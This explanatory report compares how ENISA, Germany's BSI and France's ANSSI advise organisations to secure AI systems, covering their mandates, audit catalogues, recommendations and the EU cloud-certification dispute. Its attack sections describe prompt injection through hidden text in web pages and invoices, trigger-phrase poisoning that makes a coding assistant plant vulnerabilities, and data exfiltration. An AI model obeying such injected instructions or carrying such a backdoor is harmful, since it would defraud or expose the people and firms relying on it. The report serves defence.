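# ENISA, BSI and ANSSI on the security of AI: how EU and national guidance fit together

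## What are ENISA, BSI and ANSSI, and what may each of them do about AI?

ENISA, BSI and ANSSI are public cybersecurity agencies. The European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA) serves the EU as a whole. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI, unrelated to the British Standards Institution) is Germany's national agency, and the Agence nationale de la sécurité des systèmes d'information (ANSSI) is France's. All three publish guidance on artificial intelligence, so a European company that builds or buys a chatbot could have official advice from all of them to consider.

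ENISA advises governments, helps them work together and drafts certification schemes. BSI and ANSSI give advice too, but they also protect government networks, respond to attacks as they happen and decide which products receive a state security certificate.

### ENISA and the EU laws around it

The EU set up ENISA in 2004. The agency's current mandate comes from the Cybersecurity Act, Regulation (EU) 2019/881, which also contains the EU's framework for certifying the security of digital products and services. The European Parliament's *Cybersecurity Act 2* summarises the Commission's 2026 proposal to replace that law. ENISA's executive director answers to a Management Board of representatives from the member states and the Commission.

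ENISA is a small agency. According to its *2025 Consolidated Annual Activity Report* (2026), it ended 2025 with 127 staff of its own and 12 experts on loan from national authorities. It received €26.7 million from the EU budget that year and €28.1 million in other contributions. Much of the €28.1 million pays for specific tasks, such as running the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a pool of private incident-response services that ENISA buys for member states and EU bodies to call on.

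ENISA comes closest to setting rules in its certification work, which took up about eight full-time posts and €2.1 million in 2025. The EU adopted its first certification scheme only in early 2024, nearly five years after the certification framework began. External evaluators blamed political as well as technical difficulties, and found that the framework had not ended the patchwork of national schemes it was meant to replace.

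Three other EU laws matter for this report. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates AI according to risk and sets cybersecurity duties for high-risk systems and for the most capable general-purpose models. The NIS2 Directive requires organisations in important sectors, such as energy and health, to manage their cyber risks and report serious incidents. The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets security requirements for products with digital elements, which include most software and connected devices.

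ENISA builds some of the systems used to carry out these laws. In 2025 it launched the European Vulnerability Database required by NIS2, and it was preparing the platform on which manufacturers will report under the Cyber Resilience Act. But ENISA does not inspect or fine companies. National authorities do that or, for general-purpose AI models, the Commission does.

### What the national agencies can do

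BSI is the oldest and largest of the three. It began work on 1 January 1991, and BSI's *organisational overview* puts its staff at around 1,650, roughly twelve times ENISA's. Section 1 of Germany's BSI Act (LexMea's *BSIG 2025*) places the office under the Federal Ministry of the Interior, makes it the central national body for information security, and requires it to work on the basis of scientific and technical findings. BSI describes itself as independent and neutral, which fairly describes how it is supposed to reach its judgements, but it remains part of a ministry.

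The BSI's budget is growing quickly. *Der Bundeshaushalt 2027 aus Sicht der digitalen Wirtschaft* (2026), an analysis of the 2027 federal budget plans by the German industry association Bitkom, lists a combined total of almost €248 million for the BSI's specialist administrative costs and IT equipment, €109 million more than in 2026. These figures do not include salaries.

Under German law, one of BSI's core tasks is to keep threats away from the federal government's IT. Under the earlier version of the BSI Act, it could also test and assess IT systems and components, develop safeguards and check the security of federal communications technology, according to the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, 2024). BSI also sets minimum standards for the federal administration. The Cyber Policy Portal's *Bundesamt für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik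 (BSI) (Federal Office for Information Security)* describes these standards as mandatory and adds that federal bodies report their incidents to BSI.

The office's authority over private business is newer. The law firm note SZA's *Aktuelle Entwicklungen im Bereich Cybersicherheit* (2026) dates Germany's NIS2 law, which rewrote the BSI Act, to 6 December 2025, more than a year late. The government's bill, in the papers of the Bundestag, significantly widened the range of companies under the BSI Act and copied the directive's list of minimum security measures into it. Two more bills were before the Bundestag in 2026. The *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/2847* (2026) would amend the BSI Act again to apply the Cyber Resilience Act, and the other bill would give BSI and the federal police more power to stop cyberattacks.

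ANSSI is younger and dates from a decree of 7 July 2009, according to the record of a hearing at the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament. It is also closer to the head of government, as a service of the Prime Minister under the Secretary-General for Defence and National Security. Its *Rapport d'activité 2025* (2026) reports 658 staff and a budget of €44.2 million excluding salaries, of which €16.3 million came only in September 2025, through a government amendment.

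ANSSI runs CERT-FR, the national and government incident-response team. In 2025, ANSSI's operational staff handled 3,586 security events and confirmed that an attacker had acted on the victim's systems in 1,366 of them. The agency also issued 130 certifications and 369 qualifications that year. A certification attests that a product has passed a security evaluation, while a qualification also amounts to a recommendation by the French state. The best-known qualification is SecNumCloud, for trusted cloud providers.

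ENISA supports and helps maintain the EU's first certification scheme, which covers IT products, but it has no say in whether a particular product gets a certificate. For that, a manufacturer has to satisfy a certification body such as ANSSI's. ANSSI issued its first two certificates under the scheme on 31 March 2025.

BSI and ANSSI have no special power over AI and work on it mainly because AI systems are information systems, which they already have the authority to test, certify and defend. BSI has gone furthest in building a dedicated unit, its Centre of Excellence for Artificial Intelligence, which dates from 2019. The centre coordinates work on criteria and methods for testing AI systems and is the federal government's contact point on the subject.

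### Why national security stays with the member states

The EU cannot simply give ENISA the powers of BSI or ANSSI, because Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union provides that "national security remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". Article 1 of the Cybersecurity Act likewise leaves untouched the member states' competences over public security, defence, national security and criminal law.

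The EU legislates on cybersecurity through its power to harmonise the rules of the single market. It has a reason to act because different security requirements in 27 countries make it harder to sell the same product everywhere. The United Kingdom, then a member, argued in court that this power did not allow the EU to found an agency like ENISA. The Court of Justice disagreed in 2006 (case C-217/04) and accepted that lawmakers could create an expert body to help put common rules into practice, which is a very different role from guarding state networks.

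The network that links Germany's Chancellery, ministries and security agencies in Berlin and Bonn shows what governments want to keep to themselves. BSI has a legal duty to protect federal IT of this kind. ENISA has no right to inspect it. Attribution, the public naming of the state behind an attack, is another case. In April 2025 France blamed Russian military intelligence for a set of cyberattacks, the first time it had done so for attacks on its own territory. ANSSI did the technical work with the other members of a French coordination centre that includes the armed forces' cyber command and the domestic and foreign intelligence services. (ANSSI itself is purely defensive. France keeps its offensive cyber work in other parts of the state.)

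So ENISA depends on what governments choose to share. Its Management Board said in its assessment of 2025 that without the member states' support there would be no common picture of cyber threats.

The boundary between EU and national responsibility is harder to draw for AI than for equipment such as military radios. A ministry and a bakery chain may use the same language model from the same cloud provider. EU product rules apply to the provider because it sells on the single market, while the ministry's secret uses of the model remain a national responsibility. The AI Act reflects this division by exempting AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes.

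### Two subjects under one name

"AI and cybersecurity" can mean securing AI systems, so that nobody can trick a company's chatbot or steal the model behind it. It can also mean defending everything else against attackers who use AI. For example, a hospital that has no AI must still deal with the convincing phishing emails that criminals now write using AI.

BSI and ANSSI divide the subject in almost the same way, and both add the use of AI by defenders. BSI's *Artificial Intelligence*, an overview of the office's work, has headings for IT security for AI, IT security with AI and AI-driven attacks. ANSSI's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* covers the cybersecurity of AI, cybersecurity through AI and cybersecurity in the face of AI. Defensive AI belongs with general cybersecurity, since it gives defenders new tools to protect the same things.

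The distinction between attackers' use of AI and the security of AI systems matters because the remedies differ. BSI found that large language models (LLMs), which learn from very large amounts of text and write text in reply to a query, make it easier to start attacking and let attackers work faster and reach more victims. Its answer is to increase the scale and speed of countermeasures. ANSSI's *Cyber Threat Overview 2025* (2026) covers attackers' use of AI as part of the evolution of their tools, alongside their abuse of legitimate services. An organisation can respond to these threats with quicker patching and better detection, without changing any AI system. Securing its own chatbot requires different work, such as checking where the training data came from and limiting which files and programs the model can access.

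The subjects overlap in places, because an attack on an AI system can spread to other systems. An attacker who takes over an AI assistant may use it to get into the company's mail system, or to plant weaknesses in the software code that the assistant writes.

### How attacks on AI systems work

ANSSI treats a generative AI system, one that produces text or other content, first as a standard business application that needs the same basic security as any other. Its *Security recommendations for a generative AI system* (2024) then adds three classes of attack specific to AI: manipulation, infection and exfiltration. ANSSI took these classes from CNIL, France's data protection authority.

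Manipulation means hijacking a system already in use by feeding it malicious input. The best-known form is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an LLM will read. This works because the model receives its operator's instructions, the user's question and any documents as a single stream of text, and cannot reliably distinguish instructions from content. Suppose an assistant summarises web pages for a company's staff. An attacker who controls one of those pages adds an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI reading the page to end its summary with a link to a malicious site. When an employee's question leads the assistant to fetch that page, the assistant follows the hidden instruction and includes the link in its summary. One of ANSSI's six attack scenarios is similar. In another, an attacker who has gained control of a plugin, a component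 that connects the model to other software, inserts malicious code into an email that the AI system generates.

Infection happens earlier, while the model is still in training. An attacker with access to one of the data sources can poison the training data by adding examples that teach the model to behave normally except when a query contains a particular phrase. A coding assistant might write sound code unless a query names one targeted project, in which case it inserts a vulnerability. Ordinary testing is unlikely to catch this because the testers do not know the phrase. An attacker who breaks into the development environment can get a similar result by directly altering the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training.

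Companies that use a model from an outside supplier take on the risk that it has been infected. ANSSI suggests auditing such a model or keeping it out of critical applications. Keeping the model out looks safer, because a hidden trigger is hard to find.

Exfiltration is the theft of information from a system in use. The target may be the training data, other users' queries or the model's parameters. If a company trains its assistant on personnel files, an employee with no right to open those files could try one wording after another until the model reveals a colleague's salary. The file server would have blocked the request, but the model's training data included the files' contents without the rules on who may see them. That is why ANSSI wants an AI system's answers to respect each user's access rights. A thief who steals the parameters has a private copy of the model and can use it to prepare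 better attacks on the original.

These classes overlap. A hidden instruction on a web page is manipulation, but if it makes the assistant send out the user's files, the result is also exfiltration. The guide dates from April 2024, and ANSSI wrote it mainly for document summaries, text search and generation, chatbots and coding help. AI agents that carry out long tasks by themselves are not on that list, but the plugin scenario is relevant to them because an injected sentence can cause more harm when a system may do more without approval.

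### Maps, catalogues and guides

Official advice on these attacks comes in three forms. One is the threat map, which sets out what can go wrong and where, as ENISA's threat landscape reports do. It helps an organisation decide which threats to worry about but sets no requirements, and it is only as reliable as its sources. In 2025, ENISA published its general threat landscape report with links that an AI tool had made up. The agency recorded this as a failure of its internal controls and adopted an AI policy in early 2026.

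An audit catalogue, such as BSI's AIC4 for cloud services that use machine learning, is a list of criteria that an outside examiner can check one by one. A technical guide, such as ANSSI's, sets out what the people who build and run a system should do at each stage, starting with a risk analysis before training.

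## What does each agency tell organisations to do?

The three agencies' documents differ greatly in how much they leave organisations to work out for themselves. ENISA lists threats and possible measures for a company to choose from, while ANSSI's guidance is detailed enough to cover the file format for storing a model.

### ENISA: from threat map to framework

In *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020), ENISA follows an AI system from the first business goal through data collection, training and deployment to maintenance. It lists the assets worth protecting, which include people and tools as well as the data and the model. It sorts threats into broad groups, from deliberate abuse and eavesdropping to accidents, outages and legal problems. A company that followed the report would make an inventory of its AI assets and work out which threats apply to each. The report came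 out almost two years before ChatGPT, so it does not cover prompt injection.

For *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021), ENISA surveyed the research literature and linked threats to the weaknesses that make them possible, and those weaknesses to security controls. In evasion, for example, an attacker alters an input so that the model misjudges it. A model is more exposed if its developers never trained it on such inputs, so one control is to add manipulated examples to the training data. Another is to reveal less about the model to the people who query it. Some controls can make a model less accurate, so the organisation has to weigh security against accuracy itself. ANSSI refers readers to both ENISA reports for subjects outside its own guide, such as data quality.

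ENISA wrote *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (2023) mostly for lawmakers and standards bodies. The report concluded that existing general standards, such as ISO/IEC 27001 on managing information security, cover much of AI security because AI is software, but that organisations would still need guidance on how to apply them. It also found gaps, for example in tracing where data and components come from and in testing how well a model resists attack.

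Standards bodies are still filling those gaps. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, a draft European standard on cybersecurity for AI systems, went out for public enquiry on 7 May 2026 and is listed for publication in January 2027. It should provide objective criteria for judging whether a measure adequately addresses a given vulnerability. The listing links the draft to the AI Act but does not yet show it as harmonised. If it were harmonised, companies could rely on it as evidence of compliance.

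The *Multilayer Framework for Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI* (2023) is the ENISA document that comes closest to a plan of work. It has three layers, each building on the one before:

- **Cybersecurity foundations.** The organisation secures the ordinary IT on which the AI runs, including servers, networks and accounts, and manages the risks to it.
- **AI-specific practices.** It assesses the threats to the model and its data over the whole life of the system, and repeats the assessment as the system changes.
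- **Sector-specific practices.** It adds what its own industry needs. ENISA treats energy, health, cars and telecommunications separately.

A hospital with software that reads X-rays would patch its servers and manage its staff accounts under the foundations layer. Under the AI-specific layer, it would test whether small changes to an image can alter the diagnosis, and under the sector layer, it would follow the rules for medical devices. But the framework does not set a limit on how many such errors are acceptable.

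ENISA appears to have published little since 2023 on how an organisation should secure its own AI system. It returned to AI in July 2026 with a paper on frontier AI, the most capable models available or under development.

### BSI: AIC4 and how an audit works

A company that rents an AI service from a cloud provider usually cannot see how well the provider protects the service. BSI wrote the *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)* (2021) to address this. It sets a baseline level of security that independent auditors can assess, and its criteria cover the service from development to operation.

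| Area | What the provider has to do |
|---|---|
| Security and robustness | Analyse attacks specific to AI, introduce safeguards and disclose their limits |
| Performance and functionality | Set performance requirements and check the service against them |
| Reliability | Keep the service available and traceable, for instance with backups and logs |
| Data quality | Set requirements for the data and check that the data meet them |
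| Data management | Control access to training and input data |
| Explainability | Analyse whether users need explanations of the model's results, and act on the answer |
| Bias | Examine bias where it affects information security |

The bias entry is narrow because BSI has no mandate to judge ethical questions such as whether a system treats groups fairly, according to its *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*.

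AIC4 extends C5, BSI's general catalogue for cloud services. C5's criterion OIS-06 requires a provider to have systematic risk management. AIC4 assumes this is in place, and its criterion SR-02 requires the provider to consider AI-specific attacks as part of it. For example, a translation service whose register already lists risks such as fires and stolen passwords would add poisoned training data and model theft. A customer usually needs both audit reports, because AIC4 alone does not cover the conventional IT on which the AI depends.

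The provider chooses and hires the auditor, who examines its processes and controls and records the results in detail. As under C5, the auditor can either assess the design of the controls on a given date or test whether they worked over a period. The customer then asks for the report, compares it with the planned use and bears any remaining risk. BSI recommends asking for both reports at the start and then regularly, such as every year.

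BSI does not pick auditors, take part in audits or receive the reports, and there is no procedure for certifying that a provider meets AIC4. Use of the catalogue is voluntary. Much therefore depends on the auditor's competence and on whether anyone at the customer reads the report closely. Under the explainability criteria, for example, the provider decides how much explanation its users need, so it can satisfy an auditor with rather little. BSI addresses this by having the report describe that decision, the measures taken and their limits, but this helps only customers who know what to look for.

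AIC4 is also becoming outdated. BSI wrote it mainly for methods such as random forests and deep neural networks, used in tasks like sorting images and processing speech. It did not focus on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, but developers of large language models now rely heavily on that method. As of July 2025, BSI had decided not to update the catalogue because international work on test criteria and methods was still moving quickly.

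That explanation predates C5:2026, the current edition of C5, and it is unclear whether BSI will revise AIC4 to match. A provider that wants both audits now should agree with its auditor how the references in the 2021 text, such as the one to OIS-06, apply to the new edition. KPMG, an audit firm with a commercial interest, presents AIC4 as a way to demonstrate security in line with the AI Act. An AIC4 report may be useful evidence, but it creates no legal presumption that a service complies with the Act.

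### BSI's studies

BSI has covered newer systems in separate publications. *Generative AI Models*, its overview for companies and public authorities, groups risks by whether they come from normal use, misuse or attacks, and matches countermeasures to them. Even normal use is risky, since a model can produce a convincing but false answer or an employee can paste a confidential contract into an outside service. BSI advises organisations to carry out a risk analysis before they build such a model into their work.

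*Evasion Attacks on LLMs* (2025) is more practical. BSI wrote it for developers and IT managers who use a ready-made language model and cannot retrain it. The paper uses "evasion" for any input that makes a deployed model behave in unwanted ways, including prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules). The countermeasures include filtering outside content, limiting the model's access rights and asking the user to confirm an action before the system carries it out. None of them is reliable alone, so BSI recommends combining them.

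BSI has also written test criteria for AI in finance and in public administration. The finance criteria suit systems such as a bank's credit-scoring model, where an error can lead the bank to wrongly refuse a customer a loan. The administration criteria are for federal bodies that connect an outside supplier's generative model to their own applications. They are more useful to these bodies than AIC4, which is addressed to the supplier.

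### ANSSI's 35 recommendations

ANSSI gives 17 general recommendations, then four for training, three for deployment and five for production, when people use the system. Six more cover AI-written code, services open to the public and the use of other companies' AI tools. Many are specific. In R6, for example, ANSSI recommends storing models in the safetensors format and tells organisations to forbid formats such as pickle, because loading a pickle file can run code an attacker has hidden in it.

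ANSSI's R9 forbids AI systems from automatically carrying out critical actions, such as making bank transfers, publishing content and creating user accounts with special privileges. ANSSI's reason is that most LLMs can answer the same question differently each time and sometimes make things up, which can happen even without an attacker. A person therefore has to approve any decision with a major effect on the business or on people's safety.

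To guard against hostile input, ANSSI strongly recommends in R27 that organisations limit or even prohibit the automatic actions that a system can take in response to material they do not control, such as web pages or emails. This recommendation is broader than R9 because it also covers non-critical actions, such as forwarding a message.

R12 calls for separate environments for training, deployment and production, each with its own network, servers, storage and accounts. Different people work in each phase, and the separation makes it harder for an intruder in one to move to the next. Campus Cyber's *Guide d'implémentation des recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative* (2026) comes from a French industry working group with members from BNP Paribas, EDF, Renault and other large companies. All the contributors had trouble getting access to graphics processors, the chips that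 run AI models, and the group found that the cost of these chips made fully separate systems impossible. Smaller companies are therefore unlikely to manage full separation either. The guide suggests fallbacks such as renting processor time in the cloud.

ANSSI strongly advises against retraining a model in production (R21). If a chatbot learns continuously from its users, malicious users could poison it through ordinary conversation. ANSSI wants developers to retrain the model in the training environment, on data they have selected and tested, and then repeat the deployment process for the new version.

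Under ANSSI's R25, organisations should filter the model's inputs and outputs. The input filter should stop malicious queries and those with no business purpose. The output filter should block sensitive information and details of the model's internals, and answers should have a maximum length. ANSSI also wants the system to return plain text without prediction scores, since an attacker can use them to reconstruct training data. It presents filtering as one defence among several, which is wise because an attacker can always try another wording.

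Under R29, the organisation should log the user's query, any processing before it reaches the model, calls to plugins and outside data, what the output filters do and the final answer. The text the model receives can differ greatly from the user's query, and investigators need both to reconstruct an incident. The logs may contain personal data, so the French data protection authority's rules apply, including those on how long to keep them.

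In R34, ANSSI tells staff never to put sensitive data into generative AI tools on the internet. It names ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and DeepL, and counts contracts, personal details and passwords as sensitive. ANSSI objects that the customer does not control the service, so a paid business account would not obviously solve the problem. Campus Cyber adds that companies should block such sites and offer a similar model in-house. The in-house model matters because people who find a tool useful tend to look for ways around a ban.

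### ANSSI's newer guides

The 2024 guide does not appear to have a second edition. CERT-FR (2026) still pointed readers to it in a threat summary on generative AI, and ANSSI's list of AI publications, which runs to May 2026, contains no newer version.

ANSSI has published separate guides instead. *Sécuriser un système IA agentique* (30 October 2026) deals with AI agents and belongs to a series that condenses a subject into key practices, mainly for security professionals. *Recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative à enrichissement contextuel (RAG)* (17 November 2026) covers systems that look up documents before they answer, including how they select and access their sources. According to ANSSI, attackers are already using some of the published attacks on such systems.

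Some advice on agents has become binding for the French state. *Doctrine IA n°2* (2026) sets rules for software development. DINUM, the state's digital directorate, wrote it with ANSSI's support and issued it on 3 December. Seventeen of its 20 rules are mandatory across most of the state's information systems, though not classified ones. An agent may write and review much of the code, but a person must approve each change to the shared code base. The agent must run in isolation and cannot alter the logs, and security may never depend solely on the instructions given to the AI.

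The doctrine also seems more permissive than the 2024 guide, which strongly advised against using AI to write blocks of code for critical functions such as encryption. DINUM requires stronger guarantees for critical code written with AI, but its summary of the rules does not prohibit such code.

### An email assistant under all three sets of guidance

Suppose a manufacturer wants an LLM assistant for its purchasing department. The assistant reads incoming email, drafts and sends replies, and can update suppliers' records in the accounting system. The company rents the model from a cloud provider and builds the connections to its own systems. An invoice then arrives with an instruction in hidden text to replace the supplier's bank account number and delete the email.

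Using ENISA's 2020 report, the company would list the mailbox, the model, the supplier records and the assistant's login as assets, and look for threats to each. The 2021 report offers controls, such as including the assistant in the company's incident response plan. Under the 2023 framework, the company would secure its mail server and accounts, assess the model repeatedly and check for rules specific to manufacturing. The standardisation report contains no direct instructions for the company, but suggests ISO/IEC 27001 as a sensible place to start. This is useful preparation, but the company would still have to decide for itself whether the assistant may change a bank account number.

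AIC4 puts most of the work on the cloud provider. The company would ask for the C5 and AIC4 reports to see how the provider handles AI-specific attacks. If the provider has never had an AIC4 audit, the company can only ask it questions or choose another provider. Even an excellent report would not prevent the fraudulent invoice, because it covers the provider's service, not the link the company built to its accounts. BSI's study of evasion attacks is more useful against this fraud. Under its advice, the company would filter incoming emails for hidden instructions, give the assistant as few access rights as possible and have an employee confirm changes.

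ANSSI's guide would change the design most. A new account number determines where the company's money goes, so under R9 a person would have to approve it. ANSSI gives email as an example of uncontrolled input, so R27 would also restrict the assistant's freedom to send replies or delete messages. It could still read, summarise and draft. R25 adds filters, and under R21 the assistant would not learn from mail as it arrives. If the attack still got through, the logs kept under R29 would show that the instruction came from the invoice, not an employee.

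Under R34, the company could not send supplier emails to a public chatbot, because they contain contracts and personal data. It would need a service whose confidentiality it can check. For sensitive data in a public cloud, ANSSI recommends a host with its SecNumCloud qualification. Under R15, the purchasing staff also need a way to work without the assistant when it fails.

With these restrictions, the company saves less time than it hoped. Human approval can also fail, because a clerk who confirms 200 changes a day may stop reading them. Campus Cyber suggests treating a generative AI system as a privileged user and limiting the rights of the account it uses. The manufacturer could let the assistant propose a new account number but not save it. An employee would then check the number with the supplier by phone and enter it by hand.

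## Where do the three agree, and where do they differ?

BSI and ANSSI agree on most technical measures for AI security and have set out much of that agreement in joint papers. ENISA signed none of the four joint papers discussed here, though its own advice is often similar. The sharpest dispute is over whether a cloud provider that must obey American law can host Europe's most sensitive data. It has divided the EU's member states more than the three agencies.

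### Zero trust for language models

The most ambitious joint paper is *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust*, which ANSSI's *Jointly led international publications* dates to 11 August 2025. Zero trust is a design rule under which a system trusts no user, device or component by default and checks every access. Older networks often checked users only on entry and then let them reach everything inside. In an LLM system, the other software must also treat the model as untrusted, since a hidden instruction may be steering its output.

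The paper is for system architects, operators and public authorities, according to an AI policy database at Universidad de los Andes in Colombia. It covers evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks, and has six principles. The table applies each principle to the manufacturer's email assistant from the previous section, with an illustrative risk and measure.

| Principle | Risk | Measure |
|---|---|---|
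| Authentication and authorisation | An attacker who hijacks the assistant gains all its access rights | Let the assistant's account read supplier records but not change them |
| Input and output restrictions | Hidden text in an invoice reaches the model as an instruction | Remove hidden text from emails and check replies before they go out |
| Sandboxing (running software in a closed-off environment) | A malicious attachment spreads to other systems | Open attachments where they have no route to the accounting system |
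| Monitoring, reporting and controlling | Nobody notices that the assistant is deleting emails | Raise an alarm and suspend the assistant when deletions rise sharply |
| Threat intelligence | Attackers find wordings that the filters do not catch | Test the assistant regularly against newly published attacks |
| Awareness | Staff believe a fluent but false answer | Train staff to confirm new bank details by phone |

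The company would need several of these measures at once. If a criminal takes over a real supplier's mailbox, the fraudulent invoice comes from a genuine account and passes every identity check. The company then depends on its filters and on the limits to what the assistant can do.

ANSSI's summary of the paper (2026) highlights limited access rights, transparent decision-making and human supervision of critical decisions. BSI's Markus Kühn (2025), in *Internationale Kooperationen bei KI zur Bewältigung gemeinsamer Aufgaben*, warned against blindly trusting an LLM's output and advised against fully autonomous operation without human oversight. But the principles are voluntary and don't prescribe a particular technology, so two companies could both claim to follow them yet have very different levels of protection.

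### Joint advice on code, risks and components

ANSSI and BSI released *AI Coding Assistants* (2024), dated September 2024, on 4 October. They accept that these tools help developers write code and tests or navigate an unfamiliar project. According to ANSSI (2024), their main worry is the risk from shared services on the internet. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted German-French Recommendations for the use of AI programming assistants* lists the main advice: carry out a risk analysis, invest in quality assurance teams, and check and reproduce the generated code. The investment in quality assurance matters because developers who write code faster produce more code to review.

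ANSSI's own guide is stricter. Its recommendation R30 prohibits automatically running AI-written code in the development environment or automatically adding it to the shared code base.

For the Paris AI summit in February 2025, ANSSI published *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025). BSI co-signed it, along with 18 other bodies from countries as far apart as Canada, India and South Korea. The paper describes five main risk scenarios:

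- an attack on the infrastructure that hosts the AI
- an attack through a supplier
- the spread of an attack from the AI to connected systems
- human and organisational failures, such as staff using unapproved AI tools
- wrong answers from a model whose training data an attacker has altered

The signatories acknowledge that many AI systems are "black boxes", which makes it harder to find the cause of an error or investigate an incident. This also limits the transparency that BSI and ANSSI recommend in their zero trust paper, because a company can record a model's inputs and actions but often cannot establish why it acted as it did.

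The joint text is less strict about automation than ANSSI's guide. R9 in ANSSI's guide forbids automatic critical actions, whereas the joint text's 2025 checklist says only to "limit" them. The joint text also lets organisations match the system's autonomy to their own risk analysis. It probably had to leave more room for national preferences because some twenty agencies were to sign it.

The newest joint work concerns the software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of a system's components. When researchers find a flaw in a software library, a company with an SBOM can quickly see which of its products use that library. An ordinary SBOM may omit an AI system's models and training data. In May 2026, the G7 (2026) published minimum elements for an AI SBOM, after work led by BSI and its Italian counterpart, ACN. Digital Watch's *G7 working group advances cybersecurity approach for AI systems*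 lists seven building blocks, beginning with information about the SBOM itself, such as who created it and when.

The guidance is voluntary, though Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests it could help companies meet some duties under the AI Act. The G7 agencies expect a software bill of materials to improve security only in combination with suitable tools. ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that the guidance will probably change as AI develops.

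Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* does not list ENISA among the agencies behind the G7 paper, although the European Commission collaborated on the paper. ENISA did not sign the 2025 risk analysis either, and only the French and German agencies produced the zero trust and coding papers. ENISA's absence does not indicate disagreement. In its July 2026 paper on frontier AI, ENISA (2026) recommended adopting zero trust faster and supported using SBOMs to meet the Cyber Resilience Act, but warned that zero trust requires a deep transformation.

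### How much of AI counts as security?

ANSSI's 2024 guide covers the security of an AI system's architecture. It leaves out data quality and performance, which ANSSI regards as business matters, whereas BSI's AIC4 covers both. The guide also excludes ethics, privacy and intellectual property, which ANSSI considers outside its expertise.

Suppose a cloud service that reads scanned invoices begins to misread amounts because suppliers have changed their layouts, not because anyone has attacked it. An AIC4 auditor would still look for the provider's performance checks. ANSSI's exclusion is not absolute, since R24 recommends testing the quality of answers before deployment, but the guide does not explain how to set the standard for a good answer.

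Data quality is harder to separate from security, because poisoned data are also bad data. ANSSI's R19 suggests checking the signature or hash of training files. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. It can expose later tampering, but not data that were already wrong or poisoned when the company computed the hash. To address that problem, ANSSI relies partly on R4, under which the organisation assesses how far it trusts each outside source. AIC4 goes further by also requiring the provider to check the data directly.

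BSI addresses bias only where it affects security. This would include a phishing filter that works well in English but badly in Polish, because attackers could exploit the weakness. A recruitment tool that favours men would normally fall outside that scope, however serious the discrimination.

These differences are smaller in the 2025 risk analysis that both agencies signed. It recommends checking data quality, continuously evaluating accuracy and performance, and watching for bias that could affect cybersecurity. ANSSI therefore accepts that these subjects matter to security, even though its technical guide leaves most of them to others.

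### An audit report, a rulebook and a framework

The agencies' documents also differ in form, for example in how they treat access to training data. Under AIC4, a cloud provider has to control that access, and an auditor describes the controls in a report for customers. ANSSI addresses the people who build the system. Its R10 requires that changes to data sets be approved and that administrators make them from dedicated accounts and a dedicated workstation. Under R18, a company should train a model only on data that the model's users may legitimately see. Under ENISA's framework, the organisation would identify unauthorised access as a threat and choose its own controls.

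An audit report is best for a buyer who cannot inspect the provider's systems, while ANSSI's rules are best for an engineer who needs to know what to configure. However, following those rules produces no proof for customers. The guide suggests hiring ANSSI-qualified auditors to test the system, but a good result would not certify that the organisation follows all 35 recommendations.

ENISA's framework is the easiest to apply across countries and industries, but it is also the easiest to satisfy, because it sets so few thresholds. ANSSI's guide is more precise, so a company with little security expertise would probably get more from it, even outside France. However, the guide's advice about particular file formats or products can become outdated sooner than a general framework.

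### Cloud hosting and foreign law

In R14, ANSSI recommends using a provider with its SecNumCloud qualification for an AI system in a public cloud if the data are sensitive, the system has a critical effect on the business, or the users are not trusted. SecNumCloud includes requirements meant to protect customers from non-European law.

BSI's C5 relies on disclosure. heise online's *BSI criteria catalog for cloud computing C5 requires more* reports that under C5:2026, providers and their parent companies must disclose which law they are subject to and where customer data is located, and give extensive information about official requests for that data. An American provider can therefore meet C5, and the customer decides whether the legal risk is acceptable.

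The new catalogue has 168 criteria, up from 121, and becomes binding for audit periods from 1 June 2027, according to KPMG. BSI based it largely on the planned EU certification scheme for cloud services (EUCS), which has been delayed for years by a dispute over foreign law.

ENISA released the first EUCS draft in December 2020. It required providers to disclose where data was located and which laws applied, much as C5 does. The Commission then asked ENISA to add protection from non-European jurisdiction at the highest security level. Bômont's *Technical is political* (2025) explains that this would have required the data to stay in the EU and the provider to have a European headquarters and majority European ownership.

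France supported the change, joined by Germany, Italy and Spain. American laws such as the CLOUD Act can help US authorities obtain data from American companies even when the servers are in Europe. Supporters made the same argument about Chinese law. Many French companies also had a commercial interest in the change, because they had already invested heavily in meeting SecNumCloud.

Seven countries, including the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden, objected in July 2022 that the rule would exclude too many providers and bring politics into a technical scheme. Some critics called it protectionist. The three largest American providers held nearly two-thirds of the European market in 2024, and European providers held 15%. Baltic and eastern European states facing frequent Russian cyberattacks cared more about the strong security products that American companies already sell than about a possible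 request from a US court.

Certification would be voluntary, but this did little to ease the dispute. Under NIS2, governments can require important organisations to use providers certified at the highest level, so a provider that failed to qualify could lose a large share of public contracts.

ENISA's May 2023 draft included the protections, and a coalition of twelve states opposed them. The March 2024 draft removed them and left the matter to national regulators. European companies then warned that providers would seek certificates in the most lenient country. Agence Europe's *Adoption of European Cyber Certification Scheme postponed once again* noted in June 2024 that national schemes should normally disappear once the EU adopts a common one. This gave France another reason to worry, because the Commission had not explained which national criteria could remain. The approval planned for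 June did not go ahead.

The final draft of the EUCS was still pending in February 2026, according to Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2* (2026). The European Commission's CSA2 proposal would limit certification schemes to technical risks. According to the Commission's *Cybersecurity package*, work on the EUCS "will resume", while CSA2 and the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA) will deal with sovereignty separately.

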